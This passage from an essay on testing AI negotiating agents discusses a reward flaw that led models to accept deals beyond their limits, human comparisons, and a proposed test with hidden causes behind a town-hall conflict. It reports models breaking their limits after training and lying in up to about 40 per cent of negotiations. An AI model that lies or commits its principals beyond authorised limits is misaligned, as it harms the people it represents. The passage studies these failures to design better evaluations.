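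The rewards then undid most of this. The larger model went back to closing nearly every deal, and its share of the gains returned to roughly its starting level. The smaller model broke its limit again, and against o3-mini, which it wasn't paired with in training, it did so more often than before any training. The larger model hardly ever broke its limit at any stage, so the danger varies by model.

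Bergemann and colleagues trace the problem to how they calculated the reward. A model could earn up to 1.5 points for using the commands correctly and not contradicting its earlier offers. It could earn up to one more point for its share of the gains, but none of that point if it left without a deal or made a deal at a loss. The paper defines a deal beyond an agent's limit as infinitely bad, yet in training such a deal scored no worse than leaving.

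Under such a reward, an unsure model should always accept. Suppose it estimates a 10 per cent chance that a deal would give it 0.3 of the gains and a 90 per cent chance that the deal would lose money. Accepting then earns an average reward of 0.03, while leaving earns 0. If the reward subtracted one point for a loss, accepting would average −0.87, and the model would learn to leave.

Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding such a penalty, training against a wider range of opponents, and teaching models to respect their limits before teaching them to bargain for more. They haven't yet tested any of this. A bonus for walking away would cause the opposite fault, making models leave good deals. If every exit earned 0.3, a model that expected 0.25 from a deal would leave. It would be better to reward the model with its actual payoff, including any losses, minus a deduction for each round. Leaving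 would then be worth more than a bad deal and less than a good one, without any bonus.

### People and bad deals

People accept bad deals too. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* (Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson, 2014) reports that when no good deal existed, teams were more likely than individuals to reach an impasse, which was the right result. Having a second agent review each deal might bring a similar benefit. Two copies of one model may make the same mistake, so the reviewer should probably be a different model and see the terms without the conversation that led to them.

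It is hard to say whether current models are better than people at leaving bad deals. Zhu and colleagues collected 167 negotiations involving business students, but the students never played the hopeless case. Shah and colleagues had human results for the house sale, but leaving was never right in that case. To find out, someone would have to give people and models the same mixture of promising and hopeless cases, with the same time limit and the same reminders about their limits.

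### What price bargaining can't show

In a price negotiation, the two sides disagree about one number, and nothing they say can change what they are bargaining over. Whether a deal is possible depends only on their two limits. An agent could get a perfect score in every case where no deal is possible and still never ask what the other side needs the goods for, or whether it needs them this week.

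In one of Zhu and colleagues' cases, an employer and a candidate negotiate several terms of a job offer at once. Twenty-three pairs of business students achieved an average of 87 per cent of the largest possible joint gain. Pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96 per cent, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents achieved 80 per cent. When Zhu and colleagues added software that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round, Opus 4.5's result rose to 90 per cent.

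This shows that models can find good trades among the terms they are given, but not whether they can add a term or discover that the conflict rests on a mistake. It also provides little evidence about deep conflicts, because every term in the job offer is worth a number of points. Nobody in the exercise regards the start date as sacred or rejects the other side's view of what counts as evidence.

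An agent can also get good results by lying. Zhu and colleagues estimated lying rates ranging from below 10 per cent for some of xAI's models to about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. An agent known for lying would struggle to learn another agent's real needs or to be believed about its own.

### A test with hidden causes

A better test would start many negotiations with the same conflict and hide a different cause behind each. Suppose two agents act for groups that both want the town hall on Friday. The tested agent's group can use a school gym instead. The other agent always opens with the same message, which is that its group needs the hall that day. What lies behind the message varies:

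| Hidden cause | What the other agent reveals if asked | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake | Its event is on Saturday, and it has misread the calendar | It withdraws its request |
| Missing option | It needs the hall only until six | The groups use the hall one after the other |
| Possible trade | It would move to Thursday if it could borrow a sound system | They trade |
| No worthwhile deal | Moving would cost it $900, and having the hall is worth $500 more than the gym to the tested agent's group | The tested agent takes the gym |
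| Deep conflict | It wants the hall to stay closed all day in memory of someone who died there, and money would offend it | The agents stop bargaining and ask the town council to decide |

An agent that always proposes splitting the day would do well in one version and badly in the others, and so would an agent that always gives up. The other agent's tone shouldn't reveal the right response. In some runs it could call a simple scheduling problem a matter of principle, and in others mention the memorial casually.

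The testers would record what each result was worth to the tested agent's group, compared with the best available result. They would also note how soon the agent asked the question that revealed the cause, how many rounds it kept talking after the answer settled the matter, and whether it promised anything its group hadn't authorised. A truce, like those in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, would count as a solution only if each group either got somewhere to hold its events or agreed to do without.

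At the end, the agent would have to write down why the talks stopped and what would justify reopening them. The testers could then change something, for example by closing the gym. If the hall is now worth $1,200 more to the agent's group than its next best choice, the group can pay the other group $1,000 to move, and an agent that left for good reasons should return to the talks. In the memorial version, the agent should respond to the same change by going to the council instead of making the other group a larger offer.

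The hardest part would be showing that a conflict has no solution. In a closed world with fixed rules, such as TERMS-Bench, testers can prove this, but the agent can't invent new options. In an open conversation, the agent may propose something the testers never considered, such as beginning its group's event with a tribute to the dead person. The testers would then have to ask people whether they would accept the proposal, and sometimes reclassify a case they had considered hopeless.

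A language model playing the mourners may be too agreeable and accept a tribute, or even money, that a bereaved family would refuse. The tested agent would then get credit for resolving a conflict that it would have made worse in real life. At least in these cases, the testers should check the model's replies with people who have been in a similar position.
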